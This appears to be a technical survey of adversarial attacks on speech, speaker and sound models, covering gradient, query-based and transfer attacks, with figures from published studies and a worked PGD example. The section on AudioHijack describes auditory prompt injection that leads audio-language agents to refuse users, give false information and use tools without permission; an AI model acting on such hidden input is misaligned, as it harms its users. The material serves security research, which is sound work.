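Suppose a classifier with two labels reads only two samples. Let d₁ and d₂ be the changes to those samples in thousandths of full scale, and let the margin m be the correct label's score minus the wrong label's score:

m = 4 − 3d₁ − d₂ + 2d₁d₂

The classifier is wrong when the margin m is negative. With two labels, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), so the loss rises exactly when the margin falls. The margin's slope is −3 + 2d₂ with respect to the first sample and −1 + 2d₁ with respect to the second. The budget is 2 (an ε of 0.002), and the PGD step size is 1.

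| Point | d₁ | d₂ | Slopes of m | Margin m | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | −3, −1 | 4 | 0.02 |
| PGD, step 1 | 1 | 1 | −1, +1 | 2 | 0.13 |
| PGD, step 2 | 2 | 0 | −3, +3 | −2 | 2.13 |
| PGD, step 3 | 2 | −1 | −5, +3 | −5 | 5.01 |
| FGSM | 2 | 2 | +1, +3 | 4 | 0.02 |

Both slopes are negative at the start, so FGSM raises both samples by 2. The product term then cancels the entire gain, returning the margin to 4. PGD also raises both samples at first, but the second slope changes sign after one small step. The second step therefore lowers d₂, and the classifier's answer becomes wrong. The third step would move d₁ to 3, but clipping limits it to 2.

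A step size as large as the budget would make the attack fail. The first step would land on the FGSM point. Both slopes are positive there, so the second step would return to the original. PGD would keep alternating between these two points, with a margin of 4 at both.

The smallest change in L2 norm that brings the margin to zero is about (1.16, −0.40), with a norm of 1.23. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for this change when κ is 0. PGD's second step has a norm of 2. If the attacker requires a lead of 3 instead, the smallest change grows to about (1.68, −0.84), with a norm of 1.87, but later rounding or noise is less likely to undo it.

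### Results on an undefended speaker model

Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested FGSM and PGD on an i-vector speaker identification model, which compares a compact statistical summary of a voice with those of ten enrolled speakers. They also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on it, with nine rounds of search for c and between 900 and 9,000 iterations. The table compares the results with those for FGSM and PGD at a budget of 0.002. All the results are for 1,000 recordings averaging 4.3 seconds.

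| Attack | Accuracy left | SNR (dB) | PESQ | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | – | – | – |
| FGSM | 42.3% | 28.5 | 2.23 | 3.9 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0% | 32.8 | 2.85 | 45.9 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 0% | 31.3 | 2.70 | 67.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 6.5% | 53.0 | 4.24 | 1.5 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 2 | 0% | 51.4 | 4.19 | 2.9 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 10 | 0% | 47.1 | 3.95 | 11.3 |
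| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 50 | 0% | 30.4 | 2.46 | 51.9 |

FGSM is the weakest of these attacks and also the loudest, because it moves every sample by the full 0.002 whether or not that helps. PGD's loss keeps rising from 10 to 100 steps as the additional steps push the examples further past the decision boundary. The extra distance makes no difference against an undefended model, but it can matter if something alters the recording before it reaches the model.

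With κ at 2, the Carlini-Wagner attack also leaves no correct answers, and its SNR is almost 19 dB higher than ten-step PGD's. A budget of 0.002 is therefore far more than an attacker needs against this model. Rounding to 16 bits probably explains the 6.5% that remain correct at κ = 0. Chen, Zhao and colleagues also ran PGD with the Carlini-Wagner margin as its loss and got nearly the same results as with ordinary PGD, so on this model, how an attack treats the budget matters much more than which loss it uses.

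### The 2018 attack on DeepSpeech

A speech recogniser outputs a phrase, so a targeted attack needs a loss defined for phrases. Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's open-source implementation of DeepSpeech, which processes 50 frames per second and computes a probability for every character, and for a blank symbol, in each frame. The decoder merges repeated characters and then removes blanks. For example, if "_" is the blank, the six-frame sequences "h h _ i i _" and "h _ _ _ i i" both become "hi". Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) adds the probabilities of all the frame sequences that give a phrase, and the CTC loss is the negative logarithm of that sum. Developers train recognisers with this loss because they rarely know exactly when each letter occurs in a recording.

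Carlini and Wagner minimised the squared L2 norm of the perturbation plus a weighted CTC loss for the target phrase, while capping the perturbation's peak. Each time they found a solution, they lowered the cap and continued until they could find no more. Each attack ran for up to 5,000 iterations.

The test used 100 clips from Mozilla's Common Voice collection, with ten randomly chosen wrong target phrases for each. All 1,000 attacks produced the exact target phrase. The distortion averaged 31 dB below the original audio, which Carlini and Wagner compare to the difference between a quiet room's background noise and a person talking. The 95% interval ran from 15 to 45 dB below. Each additional character in the target phrase required about 0.1 dB more distortion, while longer original phrases made the attack easier.

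One example took about an hour on a single consumer graphics card. Computing ten at once reduced the time for each to a few minutes.

Carlini and Wagner made the perturbation quieter by replacing the CTC loss, which wastes some of the perturbation on improving characters that are already right. Their loss uses a margin for each frame that drops to zero once the desired character is the most likely one. They also weighted each character separately, because some are harder to produce than others. These changes lowered the perturbation's average peak from 31 to 38 dB below the original audio. The new loss needs a fixed target character for every frame, which they took from a finished CTC attack. The resulting examples work reliably only against a greedy decoder, which picks the most likely character in each frame. A beam-search decoder compares several candidates, and its transcripts were often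 close to the target but not identical.

The attack needs more distortion for some targets than for others. Making the recogniser output nothing was easiest and needed distortion more than 45 dB below the original audio. Turning five-second clips of classical music into speech took 20,000 iterations, and the distortion averaged 20 dB below the original. Forcing out 50 characters per second, the most that DeepSpeech can produce, raised the average distortion to 18 dB below the original.

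A single FGSM step did not work for targeted attacks. Carlini and Wagner started from a recording and plotted the loss along two lines, one in the FGSM direction and the other towards an adversarial example they had already found. Close to the recording, the loss fell faster in the FGSM direction, but it soon levelled off. Along the other line, the loss eventually fell below 10, the level needed to produce the target transcript. They attribute this to the non-linear front-end and the many recurrent steps in the network. FGSM could still produce untargeted errors.

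In the quietest examples, random noise too weak to disturb ordinary recordings destroyed the target transcript, as did playing the sound through a loudspeaker and recording it again. Examples that withstood synthetic noise at -30 dB needed about 10 dB more distortion. Carlini and Wagner left open whether later attacks could survive playback and whether one perturbation could work on many recordings.

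### Hiding the change under louder sounds

An L-infinity budget allows the same maximum change to every sample, but how audible a change is depends on the sounds around it. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called auditory masking. MP3 encoders use this effect to decide which parts of a recording they can store less precisely. An attacker can compute from a recording's spectrum the level below which an added sound should be inaudible in each frame and at each frequency.

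Schönherr and colleagues scaled the gradient using thresholds from the MP3 model. At each step, they compared the perturbation with the threshold in every frequency bin. They reduced the gradient where the perturbation was close to the threshold and set the gradient to zero where the perturbation had reached it. A tolerance parameter let the perturbation exceed the thresholds by a chosen number of decibels.

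The restriction made the attack on Kaldi much harder. With a tolerance of 20 dB, the word error rate relative to the target sentences rose from 1.43% to 64.29%. Schönherr and colleagues reduced it to 36.43% by improving the timing of the target sentence. Their first version gave each sound an equal share of the recording, while the improved version used forced alignment to find the timing that best fits the existing audio. The average excess over the hearing thresholds fell from 11.62 dB in the unrestricted attack to 7.04 dB with the thresholds, and to 5.49 dB with both the thresholds and forced alignment.

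Those error rates come from 500 iterations. In a separate test with random pairs of recordings and target texts, Schönherr and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 iterations, and 98 of 100 attacks on speech produced the exact target text with a tolerance of 40 dB. Running 500 iterations on a ten-second clip took less than two minutes on a six-core processor, a short time compared with the DeepSpeech attack.

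In a listening test, 22 people transcribed original and altered recordings with word error rates of 12.59% and 12.61%, respectively, and nobody recognised the hidden text. In a second test, listeners rated sound quality against the original. They rated examples made with thresholds significantly higher than those made without, but usually still below the original, so the attack hides the noise only partly.

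*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) adds a penalty to the loss instead of scaling the gradient. For each frequency bin, the penalty is max(p − θ, 0), where p is the perturbation's level in decibels and θ is the masking threshold. If the threshold is 45 dB, a perturbation at 40 dB has no penalty and one at 52 dB has a penalty of 7. A loud sound raises the threshold, so the attack can put more energy under it without penalty, even if individual samples change by more than a normal budget would allow.

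Minimising this penalty from the start worked badly, because a large perturbation is hard to push below the thresholds. Qin and colleagues therefore first found a small perturbation, using PGD-style steps and a shrinking cap on its size, then removed the cap and added the penalty. They raised the penalty's weight every 20 iterations if the attack was succeeding and lowered it every 50 iterations if the attack was failing.

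They attacked Lingvo, a neural speech recogniser with a word error rate of 4.47% on clean speech, and all 1,000 of their examples produced the target sentence exactly. They recruited 80 people online to compare these examples with ones made by Carlini and Wagner's method, and excluded three who failed control questions.

| Listeners' judgement | Clean audio | Carlini and Wagner | Qin and colleagues |
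|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Preferred the original in a pair | 50% (chance) | 82% | 66% |
| Called the clip identical to the original | 85% | 24% | 76% |

A person who hears only the altered clip would probably not notice anything, but someone who can compare it with the original has a modest chance of telling which is which. Qin and colleagues achieved this without any attacks failing, while some of Schönherr and colleagues' attacks failed, but the two systems are too different to compare directly. A penalty discourages the perturbation from exceeding the thresholds but doesn't prevent it, so some of the successful examples may exceed them in places.

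### Surviving playback in a room

A microphone in a room records the direct sound from a loudspeaker along with many delayed and weakened echoes. The room's impulse response describes these echoes, and convolving a recording with it simulates playback in that room. Convolution is a weighted sum of delayed samples, so an attacker can compute the gradient through it exactly. The attacker rarely knows the room in advance, but can average the loss over many rooms and follow the gradient of the average. This is an application of expectation over transformation (EOT), which also works against defences with random steps.

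Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, collected 615 measured impulse responses from research databases. They added random noise during the optimisation and restricted the perturbation to frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, which ordinary loudspeakers and microphones reproduce well. They attacked DeepSpeech, trying to hide three short phrases in two four-second music clips, one with singing and one without. They played the results through a loudspeaker half a metre from a microphone and over FM radio.

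For all six combinations, Yakura and Sakuma found a version that DeepSpeech transcribed as the target in ten out of ten playbacks, both from the loudspeaker and over the radio. They played 500 intermediate versions of each combination ten times each and reported the quietest version that never failed, so the result shows that such examples exist but does not give the success rate of a typical attempt. The SNR ranged from 13.4 dB down to 0.2 dB, where the perturbation is almost as powerful as the music. At least half of the playbacks succeeded at SNRs between 4.2 and 14.6 dB.

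Without impulse responses, the attack still worked, but only with a perturbation more powerful than the music. The music-to-perturbation power ratio was about -4 dB, compared with 9.3 and 11.8 dB for the full method on the same phrase. Removing just the frequency limit or just the noise made the attack fail entirely.

Between 32% and 56% of listeners, depending on the clip, noticed something abnormal in these examples and compared it to birds or a bad phone line. None of them heard the target phrase, and no more than 8% picked it correctly from a list of eight. Yakura and Sakuma call the examples almost unnoticeable, but that description fits only the hidden phrase.

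Qin and colleagues used 1,000 randomly configured simulated rooms for optimisation and another 100 for testing. Neither Carlini and Wagner's examples nor the hidden ones from Qin's group worked in any of the test rooms. Averaging over rooms during optimisation raised the success rate to between 63% and 65% on 100 recordings, with whole sentences as targets. Adding the masking penalty reduced it to about 50%, and 83% of listeners still heard noise, compared with 6% for clean audio. The examples failed when played in a real room. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) continued this work by combining randomly sampled room responses with a more detailed hearing model.

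Making a perturbation work across many rooms makes it harder to keep inaudible. Reverberation smears fine detail over time, so the perturbation must be larger to still fool the model, and the loud parts of a recording can mask only a limited amount of added sound.

### One perturbation for many recordings

All the attacks so far compute a new perturbation for every recording. A universal perturbation is a single sound that causes errors when the attacker adds it to almost any recording. The attacker computes it in advance, so the attack itself needs no gradient and takes almost no time. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) argues that this makes universal perturbations a more serious threat in practice.

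The standard search goes through a set of recordings and updates one shared δ. For each recording that the model still classifies correctly, the search finds the smallest extra change that causes an error, adds it to δ, and projects the result back into the budget. Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues (2019) applied this greedy method to audio classifiers in *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* and compared it with a second method that minimises a penalised objective over a batch of recordings. The second method succeeded more often when the attacker had few recordings, and it could work with only one. Both methods can make a classifier output either any wrong label or a chosen one.

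A universal perturbation can also work on a model that the attacker has never had access to. Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, used this property for a black-box test. They took perturbations from a SincNet speaker model with known weights and added them to recordings for a different type of speaker classifier.

Newer models have the same weakness. The Muting Whisper attack adds the same precomputed sound to the start of every recording. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack raised Whisper-small's word error rate from 4.75% on clean speech to 99.52%.

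### Generators trained by gradient

A trained generator is as fast as a universal perturbation but tailors the change to each recording. During training, the attacker runs the generator's output through the victim model and uses the gradient of the attack loss to adjust the generator's weights. After training, each new recording needs only one pass through the generator. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Generative Network for Speaker Recognition* (2020) trained a generator to turn random noise into universal perturbations, so it can produce many different ones, whereas an iterative search finds one at a time.

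The attack in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* uses a neural codec, whose encoder compresses the recording into a short sequence of vectors called latents. A generator takes these latents and the target label and outputs a change to the latents. The codec's decoder then turns the changed latents back into sound. The training loss combines cross-entropy for the target label, a Carlini-Wagner margin and a penalty on the size of the latent change. For speaker verification, the first two terms use the similarity between voice embeddings instead of label scores.

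The researchers compared it with FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and two earlier generators that produce perturbations directly in the waveform, FAPG and CGAN. The table gives the share of recordings for which each attack made the model output the chosen label or speaker.

| Task | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | FAPG | CGAN | Codec latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech commands | 12.63% | 66.22% | 80.77% | 93.56% | 77.65% |
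| Environmental sounds | 30.21% | 92.21% | 96.52% | 77.13% | 97.17% |
| Acoustic scenes | 77.27% | 96.65% | 95.80% | 95.97% | 94.07% |
| Speaker verification | 12.43% | 82.64% | 78.40% | – | 99.80% |

The latent generator took 3.5 to 6.7 milliseconds per recording, compared with 6 to 66 seconds for Carlini-Wagner. Those times exclude the generator's training, which requires white-box access to the victim model.

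The advantage in success rate is much less certain, because the gradient attacks were weak. PGD used a step size equal to its budget of 0.01, the same setting that makes it alternate between two points in the worked example. On speech commands, the untargeted PGD attack left 54.35% of recordings correctly classified, although its budget was five times the one that let ten steps defeat the i-vector model completely. Carlini-Wagner ran for only 50 iterations. There is also no SNR or listening test, and a limit on the latents doesn't measure how much the waveform changes. These results don't show that the generator is stronger than a properly tuned PGD attack at equal loudness, though it may well be the best choice for attacking live audio.

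Liao and colleagues also avoid changing the waveform directly, but they optimise each recording separately. A frozen speech encoder turns the recording into features that describe its sounds. The attack changes these features by at most 10% of their norm, and a vocoder, a network that synthesises speech, turns them back into audio. The gradient passes from Whisper-small through the vocoder to the features. Extra penalties discourage jumps between neighbouring frames and energy above 6,000 Hz. Fifty steps take about ten seconds per recording.

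The feature attack raised the word error rate on Whisper-small to 75.43%, compared with 61.06% for ordinary PGD and 78.84% for VMI-FGSM, a variant designed to carry over to other models. Its main advantage was on models whose gradients it had not used. The same recordings caused error rates of 52.96% on Whisper-large, 42.12% on wav2vec 2.0 and 39.80% on HuBERT, another recogniser with a different design. Liao and colleagues suggest that features shared by many recognisers are less specific to one model than individual samples are. When they left out the attack loss, the word error rate was only 6.6%, so resynthesis alone does not explain the errors.

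Ten listeners judged 86% of the pairs of clean and altered recordings indistinguishable, and their transcripts had an error rate of 5.47%. In a small playback test, smartphones re-recorded 100 utterances from a loudspeaker. The model's error rate was 78.23% for altered speech and 7.45% for clean speech. Any wrong transcript counts as a success in this attack, which makes its goal easier than Yakura and Sakuma's.

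This kind of attack falls outside the usual definition of robust accuracy. A vocoder rebuilds the entire waveform, so the samples can differ from the original by far more than 0.002 while the speech sounds almost the same. A model that resists every perturbation within an L-infinity bound could still fail on such a recording.

### Deepfake detectors

Uddin, Farooq and Malik (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, tested six detectors that read the raw waveform and six that read spectrograms on five collections of genuine and synthetic speech. They attacked the detectors with FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. DeepFool treats the decision boundary as locally flat, steps just across it and repeats this until the label changes.

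The table gives the average area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine recording. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A detector that scores below 0.5 tends to rank fakes as more genuine than the genuine recordings.

| Attack | Raw-waveform detectors | Spectrogram detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.86 |
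| FGSM | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| PGD | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| DeepFool | 0.55 | 0.37 |

The results for the raw-waveform detectors look plausible. PGD does more damage than FGSM, and the two attacks that search for the smallest change do less damage, probably because they leave the scores close to the boundary. Under PGD, the detectors rank almost every pair the wrong way round.

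In the reported scores, spectrogram detectors are better without an attack and hold up better under PGD, but several oddities in the detailed results make the second conclusion doubtful. The scores hardly change from one attack to the next, and on one of the five collections each spectrogram detector has exactly the same scores under all four attacks. The figures for the sixth spectrogram detector match the average of the other five. Some of the scores also contradict each other. Uddin and colleagues also report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of genuine recordings it falsely flags. One detector has an equal error rate of 0.24 and an AUC of 0.52, but that error rate implies an AUC of at least 0.76², or about 0.58.

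The range of budgets also makes the results hard to interpret. Uddin and colleagues used values from 0.001 to 0.2 for FGSM and from 0.003 to 0.06 for PGD, and the averages do not separate them. A change of 0.2 per sample is a fifth of full scale, which is too large to be imperceptible. Plain Gaussian noise, at strengths between 0.001 and 0.05, already lowered the average AUC to 0.52 for raw-waveform detectors and 0.48 for spectrogram detectors. Noise can reduce a detector to guessing, but it cannot easily explain the AUC of 0.09 for raw-waveform detectors under PGD, so that result is the clearest sign of an adversarial effect in this benchmark.

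## What can an attacker do without the model's gradients?

Nearly all the attacks described so far compute exact gradients on the target model. Secret weights and gradient masking both keep an attacker from using those gradients, but how much they protect the model depends on how well the attacker can do without them. An attacker can estimate the gradients from the model's outputs, search for a perturbation by trial and error, or use another model's gradients to compute a perturbation that may also work on the target.

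### Estimating the gradient from scores

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, introduced FAKEBOB, an attack on speaker recognition systems that return a score for each enrolled speaker. It estimates the gradient with natural evolution strategies (NES). The attacker submits m noisy copies of the current recording x and computes

g ≈ (1 / (m · σ)) · Σ f(x + σ · u_j) · u_j, summed over the m copies

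Here f is the attack's loss, calculated from the returned scores. Each u_j is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and σ sets how loud the noise is. FAKEBOB uses m = 50 and σ = 0.001. It draws 25 noise patterns and submits each with both signs, so the sum reduces to 25 differences of the form f(x + σu) − f(x − σu), each multiplied by its u. Each difference measures the slope of the loss along one random direction. The attack then takes PGD-style steps, using the estimate in place of the exact gradient.

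Measuring the slope for each sample separately would take 16,001 queries per step for one second of audio. An estimate from 25 random directions is far less accurate but still useful. For the earlier linear model with 16,000 weights of +0.01 or −0.01, the estimate would have the right sign for about 51.6% of the samples, and moving every sample by 0.002 in the estimated direction would change the score by about 0.010 on average. Using the exact gradient would change the score by 0.32, while a random change would typically move it by 0.0025 in either direction. Averaging 200 such estimates, which takes 10,000 queries, would raise the share of correct signs to 71% and the change in the score to about 0.136, less than half the change from the exact gradient.

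Many speaker recognition systems reject a voice unless its best score exceeds a threshold, which they do not reveal. FAKEBOB first estimates this threshold by raising a recording's score until the system accepts it. On an i-vector system with thresholds between 1.45 and 1.84, the estimates exceeded the actual thresholds by at most about 0.03.

The FAKEBOB attack made three kinds of open-source speaker system recognise a chosen speaker in 99% to 100% of attempts, with a perturbation limit of 0.002 and up to 1,000 rounds of 50 queries. When the i-vector system could also reject unknown speakers, an attack took 86 rounds on average, or 4,300 queries. It took 32 rounds if the real and target speakers had the same gender and 140 if they did not. In a test where the system always had to pick an enrolled speaker, halving the perturbation limit to 0.001 cut the success rate from 99% to 41%. FAKEBOB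 also succeeded in every attack on TalentedSoft, a commercial speaker verification service, using no more than 2,500 queries on average.

### Trial-and-error search

Particle swarm optimisation needs scores but estimates no gradient. It keeps a group of candidate perturbations, called particles, and moves each one towards the best positions found so far:

v ← w · v + c₁ · r₁ · (own best − p) + c₂ · r₂ · (swarm's best − p), then p ← p + v

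A particle's position p is a complete perturbation, and v is its last movement. The random numbers r₁ and r₂ lie between 0 and 1 and vary how strongly the two best positions attract the particle. *SirenAttack* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2019) used 25 particles and set c₁ and c₂ to about 1.5. It lowered w from 0.9 to 0.1 during each run, so that the particles explored widely at first and then settled. If a run of 30 moves failed, the next run started with new random particles plus the best particle so far.

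SirenAttack made seven speech-command models output a chosen wrong word in 84% to 95% of attempts. Its success rates were 92% to 99% on six speaker models and 80% to 93% on three sound-event models. Turning "yes" into "stop" took 10 iterations, while the reverse took 160. The speech-command perturbations were fairly loud, with average SNRs between 14 and 22 dB. Du and colleagues give the limit on each sample as 800. If that refers to 16-bit steps, it is about 0.024 of full scale, or twelve times the budget in the FAKEBOB tests.

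Genetic algorithms also keep a group of candidates, but they combine parts of the best ones and add random mutations. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) reports that genetic attacks on audio models need hundreds of thousands of queries and days of computation for a single recording.

Chen, Chen and colleagues compared NES with their own version of a particle swarm attack on the i-vector system. NES succeeded in 99% of attempts and the swarm in 33%. The swarm always succeeded when the original recording scored above 1 for the target speaker (the threshold was 1.45) and never when it scored −0.5 or less. A likely reason for the gap between the two attacks is that NES uses all 50 scores to calculate a direction, whereas the swarm uses them only to decide which positions were best.

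### Removing quiet components

Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues developed Kenansville, an attack that needs only the system's final answer. It splits a recording into components, discards those weaker than a threshold and rebuilds the sound from the rest. The components can be frequencies from a Fourier transform, or patterns that a method called singular spectrum analysis derives from the recording itself. The attack is based on the hypothesis that recognition systems rely on components of speech that people don't need to understand it.

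The attacker searches for the lowest threshold that still causes an error. If the system still answers correctly, the attacker raises the threshold to remove more of the sound; otherwise, the attacker lowers it to restore some. Each query halves the range, so 15 queries can distinguish 2¹⁵ = 32,768 settings. The attack needs so few queries because it searches over a single number, while NES and particle swarms search over every sample. However, the attacker can't choose which wrong answer the system gives.

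Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues tested five speech recognisers on the 1,000 most common English words. They could make each recogniser get at least 85% of the words wrong with less distortion than a basic mobile phone codec causes. In a separate study, 61 people transcribed a partly altered phone recording, and the alterations made no statistically significant difference to their comprehension. The study did not measure whether people noticed the distortion.

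### The same i-vector model with and without gradients

Chen, Zhao and colleagues ran all three attacks on the i-vector model that ten steps of PGD had defeated completely. An attack succeeded if it caused any wrong answer.

| Attack | What the attacker receives | Most queries per recording | Accuracy left | SNR (dB) | PESQ | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | Exact gradients | None | 0% | 32.8 | 2.85 | 45.9 |
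| FAKEBOB | Scores | 200 × 50 = 10,000 | 19.8% | 31.4 | 2.71 | 0.9 |
| SirenAttack | Scores | 300 × 30 × 25 = 225,000 | 18.7% | 31.0 | 2.66 | 0.9 |
| Kenansville | Final answer | 30 | 8.0% | 8.7 | 1.87 | 3.3 |

At a perturbation budget of 0.002, an attack using ten exact gradients succeeds more often than one using thousands of queries. This is normal on an undefended model, and if the query attack did better at the same budget, that would suggest a masked or faulty gradient. The limit of 200 rounds probably explains much of FAKEBOB's lower success rate, because with 1,000 rounds it had succeeded in 99% of attempts at a harder, targeted task.

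FAKEBOB and SirenAttack stop as soon as an example fools the model, so their examples have a much lower loss than PGD's and are easier to undo with compression or random noise.

Kenansville leaves the fewest correct answers of the three, but it doesn't stay within the 0.002 budget. At an SNR of 8.7 dB, the sound it removes has about 13% of the original's power, compared with about 0.05% for PGD's perturbation at 32.8 dB. Kenansville's result shows that the model is fragile when parts of the speech are missing, which is a different weakness from sensitivity to very small changes.

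Queries also take time and money. *QFA2SR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Chinese company Jingdong charged 500 yuan per 1,000 queries to its speaker recognition service and allowed 500 queries a day. At those rates, 225,000 queries would cost 112,500 yuan and take 450 days, but typical attacks need fewer. *QFA2SR* reports that FAKEBOB needs about 2,500 queries and SirenAttack about 7,500, which would take five and fifteen days. Kenansville needs 30 queries, which would cost 15 yuan.

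Query limits slow score-based attacks considerably but hardly affect Kenansville. Hiding the scores stops FAKEBOB and SirenAttack in their usual form, but other attacks don't need them. *QFA2SR* lists one, Occam, that relies only on the model's decisions, uses about 10,000 queries and achieved a 100% targeted success rate on commercial speaker recognition services.

### Transfer between speaker models

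An attacker can make an example on another model, called a surrogate, without querying the target. Chen, Chen and colleagues tested this with examples made on two of their own systems and a budget of 0.05, 25 times the usual one. Examples made on one i-vector system always worked on others that differed in a single setting. The success rate fell to 67.5% when the training data differed and to 40% on an x-vector system, which uses a neural network. Only 5% worked on an older type of statistical model, but 62% of the examples made on that model worked on the i-vector system, so the success rate in one direction is a poor guide to the rate in the other.

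They also tried Microsoft Azure's speaker identification service, which returned no numerical scores. Of 100 examples, 26% made the service recognise the chosen speaker, at an SNR of 6.8 dB. Doubling the budget to 0.1 raised this to 34% but lowered the SNR to 2.2 dB. Azure's separate verification service rejected 190 of 200 examples as too noisy and accepted one of the remaining ten.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that fewer than 6% of examples made with conventional methods transferred to most of their targets, even when the surrogate shared the target's architecture, training data, features and scoring method. Transfer looked much easier in the FAKEBOB tests, possibly because the perturbations were louder. QFA2SR improves transfer by making each example work on many models and under many conditions. It uses loss functions chosen for transfer, combines several surrogates, and randomly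 alters the sound in time and frequency during optimisation. The random alterations serve the same purpose as the simulated rooms in playback attacks.

QFA2SR's targeted success rate was 89.6% on Azure and 96% on Jingdong. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues played the examples through the air to voice assistants, 60% succeeded on Google Assistant, 46% on Apple's Siri and 70% on Alibaba's TMall Genie. The attacker needs recordings of the target speaker to enrol on the surrogates, but these can differ from the ones the real system used. For speaker recognition, secret weights and a strict query limit are weak protection if an attacker can train or download similar models.

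### Why targeted transfer between speech recognisers is weak

Making an unknown speech recogniser output a chosen phrase is much harder. *The Faults in our ASRs* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech and speaker recognition, found that few studies of gradient attacks had tested transfer, and that in most of those the attacks failed to transfer. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues report in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* that the survey's own experiments found almost no targeted transfer, even between recognisers trained with the same data, settings and random seed.

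They first changed parts of DeepSpeech to find the cause, but transfer stayed at 0% every time. They then built a small recogniser for the spoken digits one to nine, with about 250,000 weights. It used MFCC features and a recurrent network, and it output a character for every frame. They trained five copies with identical settings, made adversarial examples on each copy, and counted how often the other copies also output the target digit. They then repeated the test, changing one thing at a time.

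| Change | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Images of handwritten digits instead of audio | 19% |
| Trainable layers instead of MFCCs | 60% |
| Convolutional layer instead of the recurrent network | 88% |
| One label per recording instead of a character per frame | 99% |
| Larger vocabulary | 19% |
| Longer word sequences | 4% |

A phrase transfers only if nearly every part of it does. If each frame had a 95% chance of transferring independently, all 50 frames in a second of DeepSpeech output would transfer only about 8% of the time. This estimate overstates the difficulty, because real frames are not independent and the decoder can correct some errors, but it helps explain the sharp drop for longer sequences.

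For audio classifiers, the 99% is the most important figure, because they normally output one label per recording. It is probably close to a best case for the attacker, since the models were small and nearly identical, there were only nine labels, and the attack had no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. Speech recognisers resist targeted transfer, but that is no reason to expect a command or sound classifier to resist it too.

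Researchers disagree about how much transfer depends on similarity between models. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* argues that a robust perturbation may matter more than similar models, and that the failed examples may have fitted DeepSpeech too closely. It cites CommanderSong, an attack that added random noise during optimisation and transferred from Kaldi to the commercial recogniser iFlytek. QFA2SR's gains from random alterations fit this view, but the digit experiments show that architecture also matters.

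Newer speech recognisers may be less resistant to targeted transfer than older ones. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) and *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* both report successful targeted transfer between recognisers that learn from unlabelled speech before training on transcripts. Untargeted transfer is easier, as the feature attack by Liao and colleagues showed.

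### From open models to commercial products

Some companies publish a model's weights and also sell access to a hosted version. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how this affects audio-language models, which take sound and text together and reply in text or speech. Its attack, AudioHijack, needs a model's full weights to prepare a recording. The attacker can alter the recording but cannot see or change what the user asks about it.

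On 13 open models, average attack success rates ranged from 79% to 96% across six kinds of misbehaviour, including refusing the user's request, giving false information and using tools without permission. None of the users' requests had been used to prepare the recordings. Success rates were much lower on one model, SpeechGPT, at 15% to 42%.

Chen, Wang and colleagues then sent recordings made on open models to three commercial voice agents. Success rates for the six kinds of misbehaviour ranged from 53% to 98% on Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and from 52% to 97% on Mistral's Voxtral Mini. The researchers had used open versions of both. Recordings made on the open Voxtral Mini worked in 14% to 65% of cases on the larger Voxtral Small, which has the same audio encoder but a different language model. Unauthorised tool use succeeded in 58% of cases on Phi-4-Multimodal, 65% on Voxtral Mini and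 41% on Voxtral Small.

These rates overstate the chance that a new recording would work, because the researchers sent only recordings that had already succeeded on the open model. They also describe transfer between model families as still insufficient. Keeping the weights secret therefore protects a model with no similar public model more than it protects a hosted copy of an open one, because an attacker can use the open model to compute nearly the right gradient for the copy.

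## What is gradient masking, and how do attackers get around it?

An attacker who has a model's weights can compute its gradient, but the gradient may not show how to fool the model. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term gradient masking for defences that build a model without useful gradients. One of its examples is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example. The label stays the same until another training example becomes the most similar, so the gradient doesn't show the attacker which way to change the input, even if a very small change would alter the label. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) adds that a gradient can also be useless because it is too small, too noisy or points in the wrong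 direction.

Papernot and colleagues considered masking a flawed defence because an attacker can find damaging changes to the input by other means. In their attack, the attacker queries the target, trains a substitute network on the returned labels and computes gradients on the substitute. After 800 queries, handwriting classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered digits, respectively.

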